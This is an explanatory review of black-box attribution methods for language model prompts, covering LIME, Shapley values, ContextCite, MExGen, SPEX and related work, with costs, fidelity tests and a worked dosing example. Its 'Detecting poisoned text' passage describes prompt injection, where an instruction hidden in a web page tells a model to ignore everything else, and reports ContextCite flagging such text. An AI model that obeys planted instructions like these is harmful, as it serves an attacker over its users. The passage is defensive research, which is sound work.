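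FeatureSHAP calculates Shapley values for parts of a prompt. For code, these can be blocks of code or pieces of documentation. Its developers tested it by adding irrelevant parts to prompts, chosen so that the model's output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP gave these parts scores near zero and did better than random scores or scores assigned by a language model. This test is fairly easy, since removing such a part from the full prompt is certain to leave the output unchanged. The developers also surveyed 37 professionals who use language models for programming, and the respondents found the explanations useful for judging generated code. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone catch more bugs.

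For longer texts, sentences are a good compromise, and *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses them. A sentence is short enough to point to a specific source, and the text usually stays readable when it is removed. Whole documents are better units if we only want to know which search result the model used. Parts of the prompt whose effect we don't need to explain, such as a fixed template, can stay in place throughout.

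### Choosing a number to explain

If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, we can explain the probability of the original answer. We alter the prompt and record the probability the model now assigns to that same answer, which doesn't require generating any new text.

Long answers have tiny probabilities, even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.5%. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert the probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear surrogate better.

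We can also explain one statement in a longer answer by using its probability given the prompt and the answer so far. This can miss a source when the answer repeats a fact, because the model can copy the fact from its own earlier text. Removing the source from the context may then have little effect on the probability of the second mention.

Some providers return only text, not probabilities, so we have to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five such similarity measures with the log probability, using a small summarisation model. The feature rankings based on similarity had an average correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on probabilities, so the choice of measure can change which features appear most important. A crude similarity measure may also miss a reversal of meaning,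 treating "the higher dose" and "the lower dose" as almost the same answer because they differ by one word.

The researchers recommend using probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them did well in several tests. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, 64% preferred explanations based on one of the similarity measures, and 31% preferred those based on probabilities. The tests are better evidence of an explanation's fidelity to the model than these preferences are.

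Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that this can stop Shapley values from adding up to the total. The calculation uses each coalition's value many times, and the terms no longer cancel if the model generates a new answer for each use.

Storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it makes the shares add up to the correct total. With ten features, it also reduces the number of queries from 10,240 to 1,024. But the stored answers are still random draws, so the individual shares can be unreliable, and a feature that makes no difference can get a share by chance. Storing the average of several answers for each coalition would reduce this noise but require more queries.

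### Choosing what replaces a removed part

Deletion is the simplest option, and it works well for whole sentences. It can still cause trouble, for example when a later sentence uses "it" to refer to something named only in the deleted sentence. Deleting single words often leaves broken text. Replacing words with a mask marker suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words, but the marker may mean little to a model without that training.

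*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. For each sample, it keeps some words and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the others. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's original label, and the other half are meant to change it. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate as usual, but to only 20 samples.

They tested it on 150 short texts with BERT classifiers and compared the scores with the words people had marked as important. The table gives the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5.

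| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The improvement is large, but an explanation can agree with people's judgments without being faithful to the model it explains. The model that writes the replacements also receives the target label, so the words it associates with that label may influence the result. LIME-LLM is promising for short texts, but this test doesn't show that it works for long prompts to a generative model.

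### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's assistant gets a context of four sentences:

1. The clinic opens at eight.
2. Patient A has a marker of 0.4.
3. Patients with a marker of at least 0 should get the higher dose.
4. Parking is free at weekends.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Patient A should get the higher or the lower dose, and it answers "the higher dose". To find out which sentences led to this answer, we treat each sentence as a feature, use the log-odds of the original answer as the output to explain, and remove sentences by deleting them.

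Four sentences have 16 possible combinations, so we can try them all. Suppose that sentences 1 and 4 never make a difference and that the other two have these effects:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Only 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Only 2 | 27% | −1 |
| Neither | 12% | −2 |

ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to log-odds like these. Unlike LIME, it gives all samples equal weight. The surrogate's coefficient for sentence 2 is the average effect of including that sentence. The effect is 3 when sentence 3 is present and 1 when sentence 3 is absent, so the coefficient is 2. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time from the full context and records how far the score falls.

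| Sentence | Linear surrogate | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening time | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Patient's marker | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Dosing rule | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Parking | 0 | 0 |

Both methods find the two sentences that matter. The surrogate has an R² of 0.93, so it predicts the effect of removing sentences well. Its weights equal the Shapley values here, because no interaction involves more than two sentences. ContextCite's actual weights would be slightly smaller, because it fits them with the lasso.

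The two methods differ more when the context contains repeated information. Suppose sentence 4 restates the dosing rule in other words, and either version is enough for the model. As in the earlier "1 OR 1" example, leave-one-out gives both versions a score of 0. The linear surrogate gives them 1.5 each and the patient's marker 2.5. Someone who used leave-one-out to shorten this prompt might delete both versions of the rule.

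### Varying a number in the prompt

Words have no natural order along which to plot an ICE curve, but many prompts also contain numbers. In the example, we can replace the marker of 0.4 with each of 21 values from −1 to 1 and plot the log-odds of "the higher dose", which takes only 21 queries. If the model follows the rule, the curve should jump at 0.

This curve shows what the model would predict if the marker were −0.4. Deleting the sentence can't show this, because it removes the marker's value instead of changing it.

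The rest of the prompt has to stay consistent with the number being varied. If it also describes the patient's marker as "positive", changing the number alone creates a contradiction. Writing all the numbers in the same format helps keep the effect of switching from "0.4" to "0.40" out of the curve. For a model that returns only text, each point on the curve should be an average over several answers.

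### What the queries cost

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who wants to shorten a prompt and needs explanations for 50 examples. At 1,000 queries per explanation, this takes 50,000 queries, which would cost over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's price was $2.50 per million input tokens, so $100 buys 40 million tokens, or 800 per query. To update the sum for a current model, we can use:

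cost in dollars = 40 × price per million input tokens

The same job would cost $200 at $5 per million tokens, and $6 at $0.15, the price of the smaller GPT-4o mini. These figures exclude output tokens. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each query, the job would add 50 million output tokens, or $500 at GPT-4o's output price of $10 per million. Explaining a model that reasons at length can therefore cost several times as much as the input alone.

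ContextCite cuts the number of queries by using the lasso. Because most sentences in a context don't matter to a given statement, the lasso can find the few that do from far fewer samples than ordinary regression needs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the surrogate needed only 32 queries. At 800 tokens per query, 50 such explanations would cost about $3.20 on GPT-4o instead of $100.

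Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two fairly small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they compared, including leave-one-out, which needs a query for every sentence. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model links one token to another, did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. ContextCite works less well when an answer draws on many sentences, as a summary of a whole report might.

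### Searching from coarse to fine

To reduce computation, MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores large units such as paragraphs and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into sentences. It scores the new mixture of units and can then split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words.

Consider a text of 10 paragraphs, each with 10 sentences of 20 words. Scoring all 2,000 words at 10 queries per unit would take 20,000 queries. MExGen could proceed as follows:

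1. Score the 10 paragraphs, with 100 queries.
2. Split the top two paragraphs into sentences. This leaves 28 units and takes 280 queries.
3. Split the top two sentences into words. This leaves 66 units and takes 660 queries.

The total is 1,040 queries, about a twentieth of what the direct approach needs. MExGen can compute the scores with leave-one-out or with variants of LIME and Shapley values. Its version of LIME removes only a few units at a time, so the samples stay closer to the original text than ContextCite's, which on average lack half of the context.

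The researchers ran a deletion test and scored how much the output changed, so higher scores are better. MExGen beat the SHAP software's method for long texts on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The biggest difference was for Llama-3-8B on questions about short passages, where MExGen scored up to 57.0 and SHAP scored 38.5.

"Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models" also compares MExGen with asking two language models to rank the parts of the input. MExGen's rankings were better, but for DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, the margin was small on one dataset of news articles (14.1 against 13.5). Asking the model takes a single query, so it is a reasonable first guess.

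A coarse search can miss an important fact when two paragraphs both contain it. Leave-one-out gives neither paragraph a high score, because removing one leaves the fact in the other, so the search never tests their individual parts.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine a coarse search with two other shortcuts to speed up leave-one-out:

- **Stored calculations:** A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the 60th sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the first 59. Reusing these saves about half of the work.
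- **Smaller models:** Scores from a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlate strongly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters. The coarse search worked because a paragraph's score was very close to the sum of its sentences' scores (correlation 0.97). But reusing calculations requires control over how the model runs, so a customer who can only send prompts may not be able to do it.

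### Borrowing explanations from a smaller model

Liu, Yu and colleagues use a cheap model to explain an expensive one from a different developer. This can fail badly if the two models behave differently, so they check the cheap model in two stages.

The first check happens once for each task. The researchers explain a few examples with both models and test statistically whether the cheap model's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's. Fidelity means how often the surrogate correctly predicts the expensive model's output on altered inputs. They stop sampling when the result is clear, or after 50 examples.

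The second check, applied to every input, is whether the two models give the same answer. If they do, the cheap model provides the explanation. Otherwise, the expensive model does.

Results on high school chemistry questions show why the second check matters. LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, predicted GPT-4o's outputs 58.6% of the time overall and 73.4% of the time on questions where the two models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%.

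Across three tasks, Liu, Yu and colleagues report that explanations of GPT-4o made with small models reach over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations at 9.5% of the cost. The 9.5% matches their results for small models that run on the user's own computer, which they count as free. When the user also pays for the best small model, their results average closer to 13%. The table shows how many times cheaper the explanations of GPT-4o became in that case.

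| Task | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Short answers to search questions | 12.4 | 14.7 |

The savings are smallest on the exam questions, probably because small models disagree with GPT-4o more often there, and each disagreement requires a full-price explanation.

The first check can also be expensive. In the worst case, it needs 50 explanations from the expensive model, as many as the entire job in the earlier cost example. It usually stops much sooner. For the 200 search questions, the whole process cost no more than about 16 explanations from the expensive model would. Borrowing still makes most sense for someone with hundreds of similar inputs to explain.

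### Finding interactions in long prompts

All the methods described so far give each unit a single score, which can hide how words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is negative on its own and only the combination is positive.

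Their method looks for such combinations directly. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. In the worked example, let m be +1 if the context includes the sentence about the marker and −1 if it doesn't, and let r be the same for the dosing rule. Then:

log-odds = 1 × m + 1.5 × r + 0.5 × m × r

With both sentences present, this gives 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, as in the table. Four sentences allow 16 terms, but only these three are nonzero, and the last, 0.5, is the interaction between the two sentences.

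SPEX assumes that most terms are close to zero in real prompts too. It removes features in patterns designed so that each important group produces its own sequence of plus and minus signs in the outputs. It then identifies the groups with a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. This lets it handle about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

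Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the classic trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, which left no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two mentions of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Rewriting the puzzle with a different vehicle and a button instead of a lever could test this.

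The drawback of SPEX is the number of queries. For 100 features, it needs only about 20,000 queries to search about 79 million possible groups of up to five features. But at the earlier price of 0.2 cents per query, one explanation still costs $40.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a group of features matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted trees learn this kind of pattern well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random subsets of the features, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

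ProxySPEX's surrogates were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear fit on four datasets, two of which used Llama models with 8 billion parameters. ProxySPEX is a better choice than SPEX when few queries are possible, because SPEX then often did no better than the linear fit.

The evidence that subgroups matter comes mainly from two much smaller models, one for film reviews and one for image captions. Trees and linear surrogates could both miss a pure double negative, where removing either word reverses the sentiment and removing both restores it. Neither word would have any effect on average, so the trees would have no good first split and a linear surrogate would give both words a score of 0.

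### What the scores are good for

Several practical uses require only that the scores predict what happens when we remove text, whether or not they capture the model's reasons.

ContextCite identifies the sentences in the context that led a model to generate a statement, even if they don't support it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence gets a high score, and a person can compare it with the answer. If no sentence gets a high score, the model may have relied on what it learned in training.

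Cohen-Wang and colleagues also automated the comparison. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its earlier answer was correct. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with these sentences than with the whole context.

**Shortening prompts.** The same researchers had the model answer again from the highest-scoring sentences alone, and its answers improved on two sets of questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues shortened prompts that contain worked examples by removing the lowest-scoring examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples with GPT-4o's own explanations and 55% with a small model's. They could remove 46% by choosing examples at random, so the explanations added 14 and 9 percentage points. The explanations are worth computing mainly when a prompt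 will be used many times.

**Detecting poisoned text.** An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else, and a model that reads the page may follow it. In tests of two kinds of attack, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. A person still has to read the highest-scoring sentence, because in a harmless context it is normally the genuine source of the answer. ContextCite runs after the model has answered, so it can't by itself prevent the first harmful response.

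Explanations can also be used to find bad examples in a prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. The table shows the model's accuracy after the removal.

| Task | Random removal | Small model's explanations | GPT-4o's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
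| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

The small model's explanations did almost as well as GPT-4o's own, so for this purpose the expensive explanations would have been poor value.

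## Why these methods explain less about very large models

LIME and Shapley values can help with prompts, but large models pose several difficulties for them. One is the amount of computation required, and most of the others have little to do with the number of parameters. People often claim that such methods break down once a model has billions of parameters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version of this claim, that surrogate methods like LIME need too much computation to scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

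### What the number of parameters changes

LIME, ICE plots and sampled Shapley values do not use a model's parameters directly. The four-sentence prompt about Patient A has 16 combinations of sentences whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 800 billion. But in a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a query to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much computation as the same query to an 8-billion-parameter one. The estimators described earlier that need less computation can often save more than that.

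Model size more directly affects methods that use the model's internals. In *ICE*, a set of fidelity tests unrelated to ICE plots, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) left out integrated gradients for language models with 7 billion or more parameters because the method needed too much memory.

The other difficulties come from what large models do:

| Difficulty | Effect on the explanation | Also found in small models for tables? |
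|---|---|---|
| Long inputs | More features, so many more coalitions | Yes, with hundreds of columns |
| Strong interactions | One score per feature hides joint effects | Yes, as with dose and marker |
| Free-form output | There is no single number to explain | No |
| Knowledge in the weights | The answer may barely depend on the prompt | Rarely |
| Many generated steps | The answer depends on text the model wrote itself | No |

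More queries help with long inputs, but they don't remove the problem of interactions. When Butler and colleagues increased the number of queries, the fidelity of a linear surrogate levelled off, while the fidelity of ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, kept rising. But ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to match the fidelity of its boosted trees on film reviews and image captions, and a list that long is much harder to read than a list of ten words. Both models in that test were small by current standards, so strong interactions don't require billions of parameters.

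### Knowledge that isn't in the prompt

Suppose someone asks a language model "Who wrote Hamlet, the play about the Prince of Denmark?" and it answers "Shakespeare". The question contains two clues, and we can delete either or both. If we delete both, the question becomes "Who wrote the play?" Suppose the results are:

| Clues kept | Probability of "Shakespeare" |
|---|---|
| Both | 99% |
| Only "Hamlet" | 99% |
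| Only "the Prince of Denmark" | 99% |
| Neither | 40% |

As in the "1 OR 1" example, removing one clue at a time gives each clue a score of 0. Shapley values split the rise from 40% to 99% equally, so each clue gets 29.5 points. Neither method assigns the first 40 points to a clue, because the model favours Shakespeare even without one.

The scores also can't show where the answer came from. Even a perfect score for every word would show at most that "Hamlet" prompted it. The model learned the link between Hamlet and Shakespeare in training and stores it in its weights, so scores for the words in the question leave it out.

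The same thing can happen when the prompt does contain the relevant fact. If the hospital's dosing rule were a well-known guideline, the model might give the same answer without it, and the sentence that states the rule would get a score near 0. That score would be correct, but an auditor couldn't learn from it whether the model follows the hospital's rules. A better test is to reverse the rule in the prompt. If the model still recommends the higher dose, it isn't following the hospital's instructions.

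Researchers with access to a model's weights can also change them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called FUR, which makes a model unlearn one step of its written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) extends this by measuring the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. Unlearning one fact may also damage others, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied on that step.

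### Answers reached through many steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the hospital's assistant first writes, "The marker is 0.4, which is at least 0, so the rule gives the higher dose." If we keep this text and delete the patient's marker from the prompt, the model can still get the answer from its written reasoning. The marker then gets a score near 0, even though the reasoning depended on it.

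*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using a method that reads the model's internals. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of important prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt fell from 26% to below 10%. A random ranking would put about 10% of them there, so the scores no longer helped locate the source of the answer.

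There are two main ways to fix this. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, works backwards by attributing the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the prompt. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, instead treat the reasoning and the answer as one long output and divide the change in its log probability among the prompt's tokens. They compared the methods on 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better. These are four of the tasks:

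| Task | Plain perturbation | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two facts in a long text | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Combining facts from several articles (HotpotQA) | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Both new methods beat plain perturbation on all 13 tasks but need access to the model's internals. The comparison didn't include LIME or Shapley values, which could also explain the reasoning and answer together, provided the developer reveals the reasoning and its token probabilities. Their scores would then partly reflect the exact wording of the reasoning, which may not matter to the person asking for the explanation.

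We can also explain a model's answer in terms of its reasoning steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this without using the model's internals, and the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Its attributions matched the behaviour of four reasoning models better than the alternatives did.

The scores also depend on the size of the units. In a preliminary test on 50 mathematics problems, Basu and Chakraborty scored how necessary parts of the reasoning were to the answers of DeepSeek-R1-7B. The score was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for whole steps, so the same reasoning looked almost irrelevant when scored by token but essential when scored by step. High scores for single tokens can also do little to explain an answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found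 that they often fell on spaces and punctuation-like separators, and suggests that the model may route information through them.

### Do the scores beat random ones?

Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest explanation scores, removed or replaced the others, and checked how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is how often the explanation's tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set did, so useless scores would have a win rate of about 50%.

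The table shows win rates for attention scores. "Replaced" means that tokens from other texts filled the gaps.

| Model and task | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

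In the first row, the same kind of explanation looks very good with one removal method and worse than random with the other. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice of method changed whether the win rate passed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. They recommend using at least two removal methods and treating a large gap between the results as a sign that the explanation is uncertain. The evidence is stronger where the two methods agree, as they do for Qwen.

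With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%. Fourteen of these were for gradient scores, which often picked words such as "a" and missed "gorgeous", and the other four were for attention. Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, so some may be no worse than random. The main experiments didn't include LIME. In a smaller test on BERT, an older and much smaller model, LIME was the best of four methods at preserving predictions on short film reviews, but came third on long ones.

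Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an earlier fidelity measure. The measure kept each word with a probability equal to the word's score, so it kept more of the text for methods that gave higher scores on average. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat six of the seven real methods, one of which kept only eight.

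They corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of words. The table shows how many methods then beat random scores on average over five datasets.

| Model | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

This is the most direct evidence on model size, and it doesn't show the methods breaking down between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The scores were already unreliable on the smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained, so the few words they scored highest may not be the ones that mattered most to the prediction.

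These tests mostly cover attention and gradient methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on 100 cases, and both methods beat random scores and leave-one-out. This is encouraging, but the model had only 0.8 billion parameters.

All these models differ greatly from the current leading ones. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, but a model with 500 billion parameters would be about 60 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B and seven times the size of the 70B version. The Llama 3.1 models also date from 2024. Many of the tests asked only for a short label such as "positive", so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

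### Whether removal tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on removing words are unsuitable for language models. They are mainly concerned with explanations that models write about themselves, but their reasons also apply to LIME and Shapley values:

- The same prompt can produce different answers.
- Tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
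- Unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows. For example, it may still label a review positive after someone deletes every word of praise.

Averaging over several answers deals with the first problem. Comparing with random removals helps with the second and third, because deleting random words also makes text unnatural. The comparison isn't perfect, since some deletions disturb a sentence more than others.

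The fourth reason is a weaker objection to the tests than it seems. If the model still calls the review positive after the words of praise are deleted, the test has correctly shown that this prediction didn't need them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a result can count as evidence against an explanation that credits the deleted words. Neither the test nor the scores should be expected to show what the model relied on instead.

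### The computation in between

Even accurate scores for the prompt don't show how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. Suppose two models both add 37 and 58 correctly. One has memorised the sum, while the other adds the digits and carries the one. If both respond the same way to every altered copy of the prompt we try, LIME and Shapley values give them identical explanations, even though the first model may fail on sums it hasn't memorised.

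One idea is to apply the same methods to the model's internals. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that takes the numbers a model computes between input and output (its activations) and rewrites them as a long list of internal features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for something recognisable.

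They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the internal features whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well the SHAP ranking of the features agreed with the ranking by measured effect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

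| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP's agreement on size was modest but statistically significant. Its agreement on direction was not significant for either probe, while the plain weights of the linear probe did much better.

Part of this failure was predictable, because a Shapley value in a linear model changes sign at the feature's average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the values over 2,000 sentences, so the positive and negative ones should largely cancel whatever the weight is. When they used SHAP values for single sentences, agreement on direction improved but stayed low. The SHAP values also explained the probes rather than GPT-2 itself, and the probes were right only about three quarters of the time. The experiment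 is a good reason not to treat SHAP values for a probe as effects inside the language model, but it doesn't show that Shapley values can't work on internal features.

SHAP and two gradient-based methods also agreed with each other without being right. On the neural network probe, their correlations with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but none of them predicted the direction of the effects.

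### Studying the internals, or building them to be readable

Researchers who study a model's internals usually look for information in the activations and then change parts of the network to see what happens, which can reveal things that the model's written text doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found that activations were better than the written text for identifying which reasoning steps mattered. Their probes could predict a step's importance before the model had written the next steps.

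Probes and sparse autoencoders have their own weaknesses. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce the activations accurately with features that play no separate part in the computation. People often name these features from the texts that activate them most, which doesn't establish what the features do. Changing a feature and measuring the effect gives better evidence, but it requires access to the model and considerable expertise.

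Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs propose training models to be readable from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder. To label the training data, they built a library of over 33,000 concepts.

The model also learns from text with some tokens hidden, so a missing token is a normal input for it. This avoids having to choose a stand-in for absent features.

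Adding the concept layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, the performance loss from the layer didn't grow as Madsen and colleagues increased the training computation about a thousandfold.

But the exact sum covers only the last part of the computation. The main network still computes which concepts apply, and that step is as opaque as before. The remainder can also carry information that no named concept covers. And the approach can't explain models already trained without it, because it has to be part of the training.

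### The case for attribution

Someone who can reach a model only through its developer's service can't use probes or a concept layer, but can still change the prompt. Changing the prompt is also the most direct way to find out which part of it mattered. A lawyer who wants to know which clause of a contract led to a summary doesn't need to know which layers of the network processed it.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) show that attribution is possible even when a service returns only text. They train a surrogate on many of the model's prompts and answers, then use it to train a second network that picks the influential sentences. After that, explaining an answer requires no further queries. However, the surrogate mainly learns which sentences tend to go together, so the second network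 could pick a sentence that matches the answer but that the model ignored. Deleting the selected sentence and querying the model again would be a sensible check.

The obvious alternative is to ask the model which sentences mattered. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with SHAP, using models that rated the quality of teachers' feedback in transcripts of mathematics lessons. Deleting the ten sentences that SHAP ranked highest typically changed the ratings more than deleting ten that a language model had chosen as the reasons for its own rating.

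Bueno and colleagues calculated the SHAP values on small models trained for this task, then also tried the sentences selected with SHAP on language models with up to 235 billion parameters. They report that the explanations transferred well. This suggests that SHAP found sentences that matter for the task in general, but it is only indirect evidence that SHAP can explain a large model's own ratings.

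Attribution can also be a first step towards studying a model's internals. Butler and colleagues argue that researchers must know which combinations of inputs matter before asking how a model computes with them. They also applied their method to parts of a network, using as features the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which move information between tokens. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions between heads than when they used a linear surrogate.
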